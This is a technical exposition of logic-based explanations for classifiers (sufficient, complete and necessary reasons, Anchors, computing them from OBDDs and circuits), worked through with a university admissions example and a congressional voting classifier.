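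| Positive features | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| W, F, E, G | admit | W ∧ G; W ∧ F ∧ E; F ∧ E ∧ G |
| W, F, G | admit | W ∧ G |
| W, E, G | admit | W ∧ G |
| W, G | admit | W ∧ G |
| W, F, E | admit | W ∧ F ∧ E |
| F, E, G | admit | F ∧ E ∧ G |
| W, F | reject | ¬E ∧ ¬G |
| W, E | reject | ¬F ∧ ¬G |
| F, E | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬G |
| F, G | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬E |
| E, G | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬F |
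| W | reject | ¬F ∧ ¬G; ¬E ∧ ¬G |
| F | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬E; ¬W ∧ ¬G; ¬E ∧ ¬G |
| E | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬F; ¬W ∧ ¬G; ¬F ∧ ¬G |
| G | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬F; ¬W ∧ ¬E |
| none | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬F; ¬W ∧ ¬E; ¬W ∧ ¬G; ¬F ∧ ¬G; ¬E ∧ ¬G |

Ten of the sixteen decisions have a single sufficient reason. The decision for the applicant who is positive on everything has three, and the decision for the applicant who is negative on everything has five.

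This notion has three names in the literature. Shih and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as the PI-explanation, where PI stands for prime implicant. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at it through abduction, or reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that account for it. They treat the decision as the observation, the instance's feature values as the hypotheses, and a set of constraints describing the classifier as background knowledge. An abductive explanation is then a minimal set of hypotheses that, given the background knowledge, guarantees the observation. Darwiche and Hirth called it a sufficient reason in 2020 to distinguish it from their complete and necessary reasons, though Lindner and Möllney had already used that term in a 2019 paper on moral judgments.

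### Minimal does not mean shortest or necessary

Deleting one value at a time produces a sufficient reason, but which one depends on the order. For the applicant who is positive on everything, we can delete W first because F, E and G still guarantee admission. No further deletion is possible, so the result is F ∧ E ∧ G. If we instead delete E and then F, the result is W ∧ G. Both results are minimal, though one has three values and the other two.

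Ignatiev and colleagues showed that the order in which a program tries to delete pixels can change the explanation it finds. They used neural networks that distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3. When the program started from the top left corner, the explanation consisted of pixels in the lower part of the image. When it started with pixels far from the centre, it found a different explanation for the same image and network.

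Finding a shortest sufficient reason is harder than finding a minimal one. With n features, the deletion method finds a minimal reason using n tests of whether a set of values still guarantees the decision, and each test takes linear time on an OBDD. For classifiers in general, finding a shortest reason is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most theorists believe is harder than NP. Ignatiev and colleagues tried both tasks on small neural networks for twelve datasets. With their better solver, they found a minimal reason for every instance in all twelve, but on three datasets the search for shortest reasons did not finish within 30 minutes. Where it did finish, the shortest reasons were often only slightly shorter than the minimal ones. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the average length was 9.4 for shortest reasons and 11.4 for minimal ones.

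A sufficient reason also need not contain any feature that is necessary for admission. The applicant who is positive on everything has W ∧ G as a sufficient reason, but would still get in without work experience, because F, E and G are enough. This applicant could lose any one of the four features and still be admitted, since no feature appears in all three reasons. The applicant with only W and G would be rejected if either feature were lost.

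### Minimum-cardinality explanations

Shih and colleagues also proposed minimum-cardinality explanations. For an admitted applicant, these are the admitted instances with the fewest positive features among those whose positive features are a subset of the applicant's. For a rejected applicant, they are the rejected instances with the fewest negative features among those whose negative features are a subset of the applicant's.

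For example, the classifier rejects an applicant whose only positive feature is a good grade average (G). This rejection has two minimum-cardinality explanations, one instance positive on G and E (passing the exam) and one positive on G and F (being a first-time applicant). The applicant would still have been rejected after passing the exam or as a first-time applicant, but would have been admitted if both were true.

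In the admissions example, the minimum-cardinality explanations correspond to the shortest sufficient reasons, and Shih and colleagues prove that this holds for every monotone classifier. In such a classifier, a sufficient reason for admission contains only positive values, because replacing a negative value with a positive one can never cause a rejection. If we set all the features outside a shortest reason to negative, we get an admitted instance with as few positive features as possible. Conversely, the positive features of a minimum-cardinality explanation guarantee admission, since making other features positive cannot cause a rejection. The sufficient reasons and the minimum-cardinality explanations differ for only one of the sixteen instances, the applicant who is positive on everything. W ∧ G is a minimum-cardinality explanation for that applicant, but the two longer sufficient reasons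 are not.

The match can fail when a classifier is not monotone. Suppose a university requires science applicants (Z) to pass a mathematics test (X) and everyone else to pass an essay test (Y). Its admission rule is (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z). An arts applicant who has passed both tests has one minimum-cardinality explanation, in which only Y is positive. But Y alone does not guarantee admission, because the university would reject a science applicant who had passed only the essay test. The arts applicant's sufficient reasons are Y ∧ ¬Z and X ∧ Y. The two kinds of explanation differ because a minimum-cardinality explanation for an admission keeps the applicant's negative features negative, while a sufficient reason must hold for every value of the features it leaves out.

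Minimum-cardinality explanations are easier to compute than sufficient reasons. Given an OBDD, an algorithm can build a diagram of all the minimum-cardinality explanations for a decision in linear time, but there is no such guarantee for sufficient reasons.

### Computing sufficient reasons from an OBDD

Shih and colleagues find sufficient reasons with a recursive algorithm that Olivier Coudert and Jean Christophe Madre published in 1993 for analysing faults in technical systems. It computes all the prime implicants of an OBDD by splitting on the feature at the top.

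With W at the top, the diagram for Δ computes G ∨ (F ∧ E) if W is positive and G ∧ F ∧ E if W is negative. A prime implicant that does not mention W must guarantee admission in both cases, so it is a prime implicant of the conjunction of the two branches. Here the conjunction is G ∧ F ∧ E, whose only prime implicant is itself. The prime implicants that contain W come from the positive branch, where adding W to the prime implicants G and F ∧ E gives W ∧ G and W ∧ F ∧ E. The negative branch yields only G ∧ F ∧ E, which the algorithm discards because it has already found that term without any condition on W. The algorithm treats each branch in the same way until no features are left. For rejections, it starts with the diagram for ¬Δ.

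The algorithm outputs a decision diagram with three edges per feature, for positive, negative and absent, and each path to yes represents a prime implicant. A formula can have far more prime implicants than any one decision has sufficient reasons, so Shih and colleagues modified the algorithm to skip any edge that contradicts the instance. For an applicant with work experience, the modified algorithm never computes the prime implicants that contain ¬W.

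Darwiche and Hirth compared the two versions on four datasets with 15 to 22 features, averaging over 50 instances per dataset. The instance-specific version was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast, and its output was 4 to 15 times smaller. Both versions took less than a tenth of a second per instance, so the smaller output is the more useful gain. They say they know of no bound on the running time of either version. A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so they represent all of them in one circuit instead of listing them.

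Darwiche and Hirth also object that algorithms of this family can miss reasons when they work from a prime implicant cover, which is a set of prime implicants whose disjunction is equivalent to the formula. A cover may leave some prime implicants out. For example, X ∧ Z and Y ∧ ¬Z form a cover of (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z), but X ∧ Y is also a prime implicant, because someone who has passed both tests gets in whichever subject they apply for. The decision to admit a science applicant who has passed both tests has two sufficient reasons, X ∧ Z and X ∧ Y, but a program that works from this cover finds only X ∧ Z. If Z were a protected feature, the program would wrongly report that the decision depended on it.

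A footnote by Shih and colleagues describes the published algorithms as computing covers, but the recursion they print finds all three prime implicants of this formula. Splitting on Z gives the branches X and Y, whose conjunction, X ∧ Y, is the term a cover can omit. The objection therefore applies to programs that stop once they have a cover. It makes no difference for monotone formulas such as Δ, because every cover of a monotone formula contains all its prime implicants.

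### Sixteen votes in Congress

Shih and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on their 630-node OBDD, which predicts the party of members of the House of Representatives from 16 votes. They chose a correctly classified Republican who had voted yes on seven issues and no on nine.

The decision has five minimum-cardinality explanations, each with three yes votes. One consists of yes votes on a freeze of physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. If the member had reversed the other four yes votes, the classifier would still have predicted a Republican. This was the most frequent explanation across the 32,256 instances that the classifier labels Republican. In the data, these were the three issues on which the fewest Republicans voted no.

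The same decision has 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contain nine votes each. One of them consists of yes votes on the same three issues and on the right to sue under the Superfund law, and no votes on the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan contras, the MX missile and duty-free exports. These nine votes settle the prediction whatever the other seven are. The three yes votes alone settle it only if the member's no votes stay as they are, because the classifier is not monotone.

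Shih and colleagues report 506 sufficient reasons for "all decisions made by this classifier": 35 with nine votes, 308 with ten, 143 with eleven, 19 with twelve and one with thirteen. This cannot be the total for all 65,536 possible voting records, because every decision has a sufficient reason and these 506 cover at most 29,080 records. A reason with nine votes applies to 2⁷ = 128 records, a reason with ten votes to 64, and so on. The figure probably refers to a smaller set of decisions, perhaps those on the members in the dataset.

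Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same votes and explained their decisions on the same member. They found sufficient reasons with three, four, five and five votes, and suggested that neural networks may generalise better than Bayesian networks or allow a more concise interpretation. Because each method finds minimal reasons for a different classifier, the comparison shows how much the length of a reason depends on the classifier, not which method is better. The naive Bayes classifier was 91.0 per cent accurate and the networks at least 92 per cent, yet the networks' reasons for the same prediction contained about half as many votes or fewer.

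### Anchors: high probability instead of certainty

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision, whereas the Anchors tool finds a set of facts that makes it highly probable. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, defines the precision of such a set as the probability that the classifier makes the same decision on a random input that satisfies it. The tool looks for a set that reaches a precision threshold, 0.95 by default, and applies to as many inputs as possible. A sufficient reason has a precision of exactly 1 under any distribution, but finding one requires a logical description of the classifier, while Anchors only requires running it.

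In the admissions example, the classifier admits applicants with W and F unless they have neither E nor G, so W ∧ F is not a sufficient reason for either decision. According to the Bayesian network, 6.6 per cent of applicants with W and F have neither E nor G. The precision of W ∧ F for admission is therefore 0.934, which would meet a threshold of 0.90. If the four combinations of E and G were equally probable, the precision would be 0.75.

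*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) shows how far an anchor can be from a sufficient reason. Its example classifier sorts animals into seven classes with one small decision tree per class. Each tree tests one feature and returns a score, and the class with the highest score wins. The anchor for classifying a pit viper as a reptile is that it has no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. All four facts are also true of a toad in the same dataset, which the classifier labels an amphibian. A sufficient reason for the viper has six facts: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Each of these gives one of the six rival classes its lower score, so "reptile" has the highest score whether or not the animal is venomous.

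None of the seven trees tests for hair or teeth, so half of the facts in the anchor cannot affect the decision. A sufficient reason cannot include such facts because it is minimal. *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports the same fault in anchors for a text classifier, four of which included the word "indie" although the classifier did not depend on it. The paper attributes the fault to the tool's search procedure, since an exhaustive search would never return such a word.

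Two groups of experiments measured how often anchors hold. The viper study used boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and checked whether each anchor had a counterexample among all possible inputs. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) estimated the precision of anchors for neural networks with two-valued weights. They described the network and the anchor as a logical formula and counted the inputs that satisfied it with and without the predicted class. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) gives the results of both.

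| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample (boosted trees) | Counted precision, all inputs (neural networks) | Counted precision, nearby inputs (neural networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 80.5% | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| lending | 3.0% | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| recidivism | 99.4% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| compas (recidivism) | 84.4% | not measured | not measured |
| german (credit) | 99.7% | not measured | not measured |

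An anchor with a precision of 0.99 may well have a counterexample, and the tool does not guarantee otherwise, so the first column of percentages is weaker evidence against it than it looks. The counts test the precision that the tool reports. For the 300 inputs that Narodytska and colleagues sampled from each dataset, it reported an average precision of over 0.99, well above the counted values.

The counts also have weaknesses. Exact counting was not feasible even for these small networks, so Narodytska and colleagues used an approximate counter that guarantees a result within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of 0.8. Earlier tests of the counter had found errors of only about 4 per cent. A count also gives every combination of feature values the same weight, while the tool estimates precision on the distribution from which it draws its samples. This difference may explain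 part of the gap, just as the precision of W ∧ F is 0.934 or 0.75 depending on the distribution. The gap narrowed but did not close when Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor.

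## The complete reason behind a decision and how a circuit yields it

Darwiche and Hirth represent all the sufficient reasons for a decision in a single circuit. The circuit computes the disjunction of those reasons, which they call the complete reason.

For the applicant who is positive on everything, the complete reason is (W ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ F ∧ E) ∨ (F ∧ E ∧ G), which is Δ itself. For the applicant whose only positive feature is a good grade average, the two sufficient reasons ¬W ∧ ¬F and ¬W ∧ ¬E combine into ¬W ∧ (¬F ∨ ¬E). The university rejected this applicant because they had no work experience and either were not applying for the first time or had not passed the exam.

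An applicant whose only positive feature is work experience is also rejected, but the complete reason for this rejection is ¬G ∧ (¬F ∨ ¬E). The first applicant does not satisfy this formula, so the two rejections have no sufficient reason in common. If they shared one, both applicants would satisfy it and hence both complete reasons.

*On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022) describes the complete reason as a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining a decision. A weaker formula that still guaranteed the decision would include combinations of facts that are not true of the applicant, and a stronger one would leave out some that are. Although the condition is called necessary, someone who fails it can still get the same decision. For example, the complete reason for admitting someone with only W and G is W ∧ G, but the classifier also admits people who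 have only F, E and G.

### Recovering the sufficient reasons

The prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons, so the sufficient reasons can all be recovered from their disjunction. This does not hold for every disjunction of terms, because a formula can be written using only some of its prime implicants. For example, (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) leaves out the prime implicant X ∧ Y.

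The consensus rule produces the missing term. When one term contains a variable and another contains its negation, the rule drops that variable and joins what is left of the two terms, unless the result contradicts itself. For example, it derives X ∧ Y from X ∧ Z and Y ∧ ¬Z. A classical result shows that applying this rule until it yields nothing new, then deleting every term that contains another, gives all the prime implicants of a disjunction of terms.

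Applying the consensus rule and deleting terms that contain another term both leave the complete reason unchanged. All its terms describe the same instance, so no variable is positive in one term and negative in another, and the consensus rule never applies. No term contains another, because each is a minimal set of literals. The terms are therefore already the full list of prime implicants.

The same formula can often be written much more briefly than as a list of terms. Suppose a degree has 20 requirements and a student can meet each of them in two ways, Aᵢ or Bᵢ. The rule for graduating is

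(A₁ ∨ B₁) ∧ (A₂ ∨ B₂) ∧ … ∧ (A₂₀ ∨ B₂₀).

A student who has met every requirement in both ways has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sufficient reasons for graduating, since each reason includes one way of meeting each requirement. The complete reason is the formula above, a circuit with 21 gates and 60 wires.

### Consensus, then filtering

Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason in two steps from a Decision-DNNF for the class that the classifier chose:

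1. Consensus: add μ ∧ ν as a third input to every or-gate (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν).
2. Filtering: replace every literal that is false of the instance with the constant false.

The first step leaves the function unchanged because, if μ and ν are both true, one of the two original inputs is true whatever the value of X. The second step removes some satisfying instances, and the added gates ensure that it removes the right ones.

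The OBDD with the order W, F, E, G has six nodes. The table shows what each node computes and what remains of it for the applicant who is positive on everything. F₁ tests F when W is positive, and F₂ tests F when W is negative. E₁ tests E when W and F are both positive, and E₂ tests E when W is negative and F is positive.

| Node | Function | After filtering alone | After consensus and filtering |
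|---|---|---|---|
| G | G | G | G |
| E₁ | E ∨ (¬E ∧ G) | E | E ∨ G |
| E₂ | E ∧ G | E ∧ G | E ∧ G |
| F₁ | (F ∧ E₁) ∨ (¬F ∧ G) | F ∧ E | G ∨ (F ∧ E) |
| F₂ | F ∧ E₂ | F ∧ E ∧ G | F ∧ E ∧ G |
| W | (W ∧ F₁) ∨ (¬W ∧ F₂) | W ∧ F ∧ E | (W ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ F ∧ E) ∨ (F ∧ E ∧ G) |

Filtering alone leaves only W ∧ F ∧ E, which is the applicant's own path through the diagram. This omits the reason W ∧ G because the diagram tests F and E before G. Applicants with W and G who lack F or E are admitted through the branches for ¬F and ¬E, and filtering deletes those branches.

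The consensus gates restore reasons that filtering would lose. At E₁, a pass leads to admission and a fail leads to the G node, so the conjunction of the two branches is G. An applicant who reaches E₁ with a good grade average is therefore admitted whatever the exam result. At F₁, the conjunction of E ∨ G and G is again G, which becomes W ∧ G at the root. The root's consensus gate takes the conjunction of G ∨ (F ∧ E) and F ∧ E ∧ G. The result, F ∧ E ∧ G, is the reason that does not depend on work experience.

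The proof that this always works has three parts. First, the filtered circuit guarantees the decision, because replacing literals with false in a circuit of and-gates and or-gates cannot turn its output from false to true. Second, every set of the instance's values that guarantees the original circuit also guarantees the filtered one. The inputs of an and-gate share no variables, so the set splits into separate subsets, one guaranteeing each input. At an or-gate that branches on X, a set that includes the value of X guarantees the matching branch. A set without a value for X must guarantee both branches, and hence the consensus gate. Third, only literals of the instance remain in the filtered circuit, so its prime implicants contain no others. The minimal sets that guarantee the filtered circuit are therefore the sufficient reasons.

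For a rejection, we first swap the yes and no endings of the OBDD. For the applicant whose only positive feature is the grade average, F₁ becomes false and F₂ becomes ¬F ∨ ¬E after consensus and filtering, so the root becomes ¬W ∧ (¬F ∨ ¬E). This is the same complete reason we found above from the list.

Each or-gate and its two and-gates together have six wires, and consensus adds three, so the circuit grows by at most half. Consensus is needed only once per class, and filtering takes one pass per instance. The total time is linear in the size of the circuit, even when the decision has exponentially many sufficient reasons.

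### Questions that a monotone circuit answers quickly

Darwiche and Hirth call the result a reason circuit. It is generally not AND-decomposable, because the two branches that a consensus gate joins can share variables, as F₁ and F₂ do. The consensus gate can also be true at the same time as the other inputs of its or-gate, so the counting method for d-DNNF circuits would give wrong totals.

Filtering leaves each variable with only one sign, which makes the circuit monotone, so changing a literal from false to true can never turn the output from true to false. The circuit is therefore satisfiable exactly when it outputs true with all its literals set to true, and always true exactly when it outputs true with all of them set to false. Each check takes one pass through the circuit.

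Other questions reduce to the same kind of pass:

- Do some of the applicant's feature values guarantee the decision? Set those literals to true and the rest to false. For the applicant who is positive on everything, W and E alone make all three terms false, so they are not enough.
- Does one value appear in every sufficient reason? Set that literal to false and the rest to true. For the rejected applicant with only a good grade average, setting ¬W to false makes ¬W ∧ (¬F ∨ ¬E) false, so the lack of work experience is part of every reason. Setting ¬F to false leaves the formula true.
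- Is there only one sufficient reason? Collect the values that appear in every reason, with one pass per feature, and check whether they guarantee the decision by themselves.

We can also remove a feature by replacing its literals with true. The resulting formula holds whenever some value of the feature would satisfy the original. The test for biased decisions in a later section uses this operation. None of these computations requires listing the sufficient reasons.

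### Quantifying literals

Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, express the complete reason with a logical operator. Write φ|ℓ for the formula φ conditioned on the literal ℓ. Universally quantifying ℓ from φ gives

∀ℓ·φ = (ℓ ∨ φ|¬ℓ) ∧ φ|ℓ.

The operation can be read as selecting among the instances that satisfy φ. It keeps every such instance that contains ℓ, and keeps one that contains ¬ℓ only if the instance would still satisfy φ after ¬ℓ was changed to ℓ.

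The earlier rule with separate tests for science and arts applicants, φ = (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z), gives ∀Z·φ = X ∧ (Y ∨ Z). The operator removes the arts applicant who passed only the essay test, because a science applicant with the same results would be rejected. It keeps the arts applicant who passed both tests. The formula X ∧ (Y ∨ Z) is also the complete reason for admitting a science applicant who passed both tests, since quantifying X and Y as well does not change it.

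We quantify every literal of the instance, in any order, from its class formula φ. Darwiche and Marquis prove that another instance satisfies the result exactly when the values it shares with the original instance guarantee φ. This happens exactly when the shared values include a sufficient reason, so the quantified formula is the complete reason. The definition of quantification also explains the earlier algorithm. If X is positive in the instance, quantifying it from (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν) gives (X ∧ μ) ∨ (μ ∧ ν), the gate that remains after consensus and filtering.

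Whether an algorithm can apply the operator gate by gate follows from the definition. For an and-gate,

∀ℓ·(φ ∧ ψ) = (ℓ ∨ (φ|¬ℓ ∧ ψ|¬ℓ)) ∧ φ|ℓ ∧ ψ|ℓ.

Since ℓ ∨ (φ|¬ℓ ∧ ψ|¬ℓ) equals (ℓ ∨ φ|¬ℓ) ∧ (ℓ ∨ ψ|¬ℓ), ∀ℓ·(φ ∧ ψ) equals (∀ℓ·φ) ∧ (∀ℓ·ψ). So we can always quantify the inputs of an and-gate separately.

Or-gates can fail. X ∨ ¬X is always true, and so is ∀X·(X ∨ ¬X). But ∀X·X is X and ∀X·¬X is false, and the disjunction of these two is only X. The trouble is that X occurs on both sides of the gate. If the inputs φ and ψ share no variables, at most one of them, say φ, mentions the variable of ℓ. Conditioning then leaves ψ unchanged, and

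∀ℓ·(φ ∨ ψ) = (ℓ ∨ φ|¬ℓ ∨ ψ) ∧ (φ|ℓ ∨ ψ) = (∀ℓ·φ) ∨ ψ.

Quantification introduces no new variables, so the inputs still share none when we turn to the next literal.

In an OR-decomposable circuit, the operator therefore passes through every gate down to the literals. There ∀ℓ·ℓ is ℓ and ∀ℓ·¬ℓ is false, so the whole computation consists of filtering, without any consensus gates. For example, negating the three terms of Δ gives an OR-decomposable circuit for rejection:

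(¬W ∨ ¬G) ∧ (¬W ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬E) ∧ (¬F ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬G).

For the rejected applicant with only a good grade average, we replace ¬G with false and get ¬W ∧ (¬W ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬E) ∧ (¬F ∨ ¬E), which simplifies to ¬W ∧ (¬F ∨ ¬E). This is why Zhang and Darwiche's compiler for Bayesian networks produces OR-decomposable circuits.

Any conjunction of clauses is OR-decomposable, because a clause contains each variable at most once. If a classifier's admission rule is given as a list of clauses, the complete reason for an admission can therefore be computed in linear time without compilation, even though testing such a list for satisfiability is NP-complete. Explaining a rejection this way requires a separate list of clauses for the negated rule, which can be far longer. The degree rule has 20 clauses, while its negation needs 2²⁰. Complete reasons can also be computed efficiently from SDDs (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022).

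### A proof calculus that finds the same reasons

Philosophers have long distinguished proofs that only establish a conclusion from proofs that also give the reasons why it is true. An explanatory sequent calculus formalizes the second kind with inference rules whose premises are the reasons for their conclusions. In this calculus, a proof that an instance satisfies a class formula yields the sufficient reasons for the decision. Unlike standard sequent rules, these rules can act on connectives deep inside a formula.

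For the formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) and an applicant with X, Y and Z, the rules break the formula into X ∨ Y, X ∨ ¬Z, Z ∨ Y and Z ∨ ¬Z. When one side of a disjunction is false for the applicant, the proof sets that side aside as a condition and continues with the other. The first three parts give "X or Y", "X" and "Z or Y", and the fourth adds nothing because it holds for everyone. Combining these and deleting sets that are not minimal leaves X ∧ Z and X ∧ Y, the second of which a cover can miss.

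In this example, the calculus multiplies the formula out into clauses and filters them, much as one would with an OR-decomposable circuit. It works directly on the formula, without compiling it into a circuit. But the proof is a branching tree whose height can reach the length of the formula, so the proof can be exponentially large.

### The cost of listing reasons

A reason circuit takes linear time to build, but listing a million sufficient reasons takes at least a million steps. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a listing algorithm runs in output-polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the combined size of the circuit and the list.

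de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, give an algorithm that meets a stricter standard for the prime implicants of a whole class formula. It returns any k of them, or all if there are fewer, in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit, so a user can stop at any point. To find the next one, the algorithm assumes that the current list is complete and works out what the lists for the branches must then be. It continues down the circuit until it reaches a contradiction, which reveals a missing term for some gate, and then extends this term into a new prime implicant of the whole formula.

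An algorithm can list a function's prime implicants in output-polynomial time because the function always has at least as many of them as either of its branches. If the algorithm works up from the circuit's inputs, it never has to store an intermediate list longer than the final one.

The sufficient reasons for a decision can be found by listing all the classifier's prime implicants and keeping those that match the instance, but this can take exponential time. For example, a classifier that accepts an instance when an odd number of its n features are positive has 2ⁿ⁻¹ prime implicants, each of them a complete instance, but every decision has only one sufficient reason.

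Working from the instance avoids that waste, but a branch can have more sufficient reasons than the whole decision. For the applicant with F, E and G but no work experience, the branch for positive W has two sufficient reasons, G and F ∧ E, while the decision has only one, F ∧ E ∧ G. Darwiche and Hirth's procedure lists the sufficient reasons for both branches of every or-gate, combines the lists and deletes any reason that contains another. Suppose the degree rule above applies only to students with some feature X, and students without X must meet all 20 requirements in both ways. A student without X who graduates has a single sufficient reason, with 40 values, but the procedure would still build the list of 1,048,576 reasons for the other branch.

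de Colnet and Marquis give evidence that no algorithm avoids this difficulty in general. They prove that an output-polynomial algorithm for listing sufficient reasons from OBDDs, or even from decision trees, would also solve the minimal transversal problem in output-polynomial time. This problem starts with a collection of sets and asks for every minimal set that has at least one element in common with each of them. The clauses W ∨ F, W ∨ E, W ∨ G, F ∨ G and E ∨ G, whose conjunction is Δ, give a small example. The minimal sets that include a literal from every clause are {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}, the three sufficient reasons of the applicant who is positive on everything.

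Whether the transversal problem has an output-polynomial algorithm is a long-standing open question, so the result is weaker evidence of hardness than a proof of NP-hardness. De Colnet and Marquis leave a stronger result to future work. For decision trees, they point to a method only somewhat slower than polynomial, which converts the tree and the instance into a monotone conjunction of clauses in polynomial time, then lists the prime implicants with a known quasi-polynomial algorithm.

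Counting sufficient reasons is also hard, since deciding whether a decision has at least a given number of them is NP-hard, even for monotone functions. Finding one is easy on an OBDD or a decision tree with the deletion method from the previous section.

Naive Bayes classifiers are an exception. The 2022 article by Darwiche and Hirth cites a result that one can find a sufficient reason for their decisions in log-linear time and list all of them with only polynomial time between one and the next. The weights show why. The applicant who is positive on everything has log-odds of 5.82. Leaving a feature open can lower this total by at most the difference between its two weights, which is 5.37 for W, 2.23 for F, 1.33 for E and 5.57 for G. The remaining features guarantee admission as long as these losses add up to no more than 5.82. We can leave open F and E together (3.56), W alone or G alone,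 but we can't add another feature to any of these sets. The remaining features in these cases are {W, G}, {F, E, G} and {W, F, E}, so we can find every sufficient reason for this decision from the weights, without a circuit.

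## Necessary reasons, counterfactual statements and features with many values

The complete reason also determines which changes would reverse a decision. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, define a necessary reason as a prime implicate of the complete reason, which is a minimal "at least one of these holds" clause that the complete reason implies. For the applicant who is positive on every feature, the complete reason is Δ, so the necessary reasons are the five prime implicates of Δ, each a pair of features. The university rejects the applicant if they lose both features of any pair. Losing a single feature does not lead to rejection, and neither does losing both F and E, because W ∧ G still guarantees admission.

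| Positive features | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, F, E, G | admit | W ∧ G; W ∧ F ∧ E; F ∧ E ∧ G | W ∨ F; W ∨ E; W ∨ G; F ∨ G; E ∨ G |
| W, G | admit | W ∧ G | W; G |
| F, G | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬E | ¬W; ¬E |
| G | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬F; ¬W ∧ ¬E | ¬W; ¬F ∨ ¬E |
| none | reject | ¬W ∧ ¬F; ¬W ∧ ¬E; ¬W ∧ ¬G; ¬F ∧ ¬G; ¬E ∧ ¬G | ¬W ∨ ¬G; ¬W ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬E; ¬F ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬G |

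The applicant with only a good grade average would get in with work experience, or by being a first-time applicant who passed the exam.

If we remove the values in a necessary reason from the instance, the remaining values no longer guarantee the decision, so some way of filling the gaps produces a different one. The new values must all differ from the ones removed, because otherwise removing fewer values would have been enough and the necessary reason would not be minimal. A yes/no feature can change in only one way, so flipping exactly the features in a necessary reason always reverses the decision.

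Changing more features than those in a necessary reason may not reverse the decision. Darwiche and Hirth give the example (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z) and an instance in which X, Y and Z are all true. Each of the three is a necessary reason. Changing X alone or Y alone reverses the decision, but changing both leaves it positive, now with the sufficient reason ¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z. The admissions classifier is monotone, so once an admitted applicant has lost enough features to be rejected, losing more cannot reverse the rejection.

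In Darwiche and Hirth's 2020 paper, "necessary reason" instead meant a decision's only sufficient reason. From here on, the term has its 2022 meaning. Alexey Ignatiev and three co-authors had already formalised the 2022 idea in 2020 as the contrastive explanation, a minimal set of an instance's values such that the remaining values do not guarantee the decision. Darwiche and Ji prove that the two definitions are equivalent.

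### Duality and the cost of computing necessary reasons

Every necessary reason shares at least one value with every sufficient reason. If it shared none with some sufficient reason, we could change all the features in the necessary reason and leave that sufficient reason intact, so the decision would not change. Conversely, every minimal set that shares a value with every sufficient reason is a necessary reason. The same holds with the two kinds of reason exchanged, so the full list of either kind determines the other.

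In the last row of the table, for example, the applicant with no positive features has five pairs as sufficient reasons. The minimal sets that share an element with every pair are {¬W, ¬G}, {¬W, ¬F, ¬E} and {¬F, ¬E, ¬G}. These involve the same features as the sufficient reasons in the first row, because the features this applicant could gain to be admitted are the ones that guarantee admission.

Although each list determines the other, their shortest members differ greatly in difficulty. Darwiche and Ji start from a complete reason in the form of a monotone, OR-decomposable circuit, which one can obtain in linear time from decision trees, OBDDs and SDDs. One pass finds the length of the shortest necessary reason:

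- A literal has length 1.
- An or-gate has the sum of its inputs' lengths. To guarantee "one or the other", a clause must cover both inputs, and these share no variables that could count for both.
- An and-gate has the smallest of its inputs' lengths, because a clause that follows from one input follows from the whole gate.

For the complete reason ¬W ∧ (¬F ∨ ¬E), the or-gate has length 2 and the literal ¬W has length 1, so the shortest necessary reason is ¬W. To list all the shortest necessary reasons, the algorithm ignores any and-gate input that is longer than that gate's shortest input and combines the rest. This takes O(M·E) time, where M is the number of shortest necessary reasons and E is the number of wires in the circuit.

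A decision tree's decision also has few necessary reasons of any length, at most one for each leaf whose class differs from the instance's. Reaching such a leaf requires changing the values that conflict with its path, so each leaf gives at most one minimal set of features. Shortest sufficient reasons are much harder to find. Deciding whether a decision tree's decision has a sufficient reason with at most k values is NP-complete, and there can be exponentially many shortest ones. Darwiche and Ji search for them by allowing no values, then one, then two, and so on, stopping at the first length that succeeds.

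They tested four programs on ten learned decision trees and five decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks, with 13,963 instances in total and a limit of 60 seconds for each. The program that lists all sufficient reasons failed to finish on 2,222 instances, and the one that lists only the shortest failed on 37. The program that lists all necessary reasons failed on 19, all from the compiled graphs, and the one for the shortest necessary reasons always finished. For a tree trained on handwritten digits, a decision had on average 1,833 sufficient reasons and 104 necessary ones. The first average leaves out the 622 decisions whose sufficient reasons took too long to list, so the real gap is probably wider. The compiled graphs do not show the same pattern. On one, named mooring, a decision had on average 145 sufficient reasons and 216 necessary ones.

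### "Because" and "even if"

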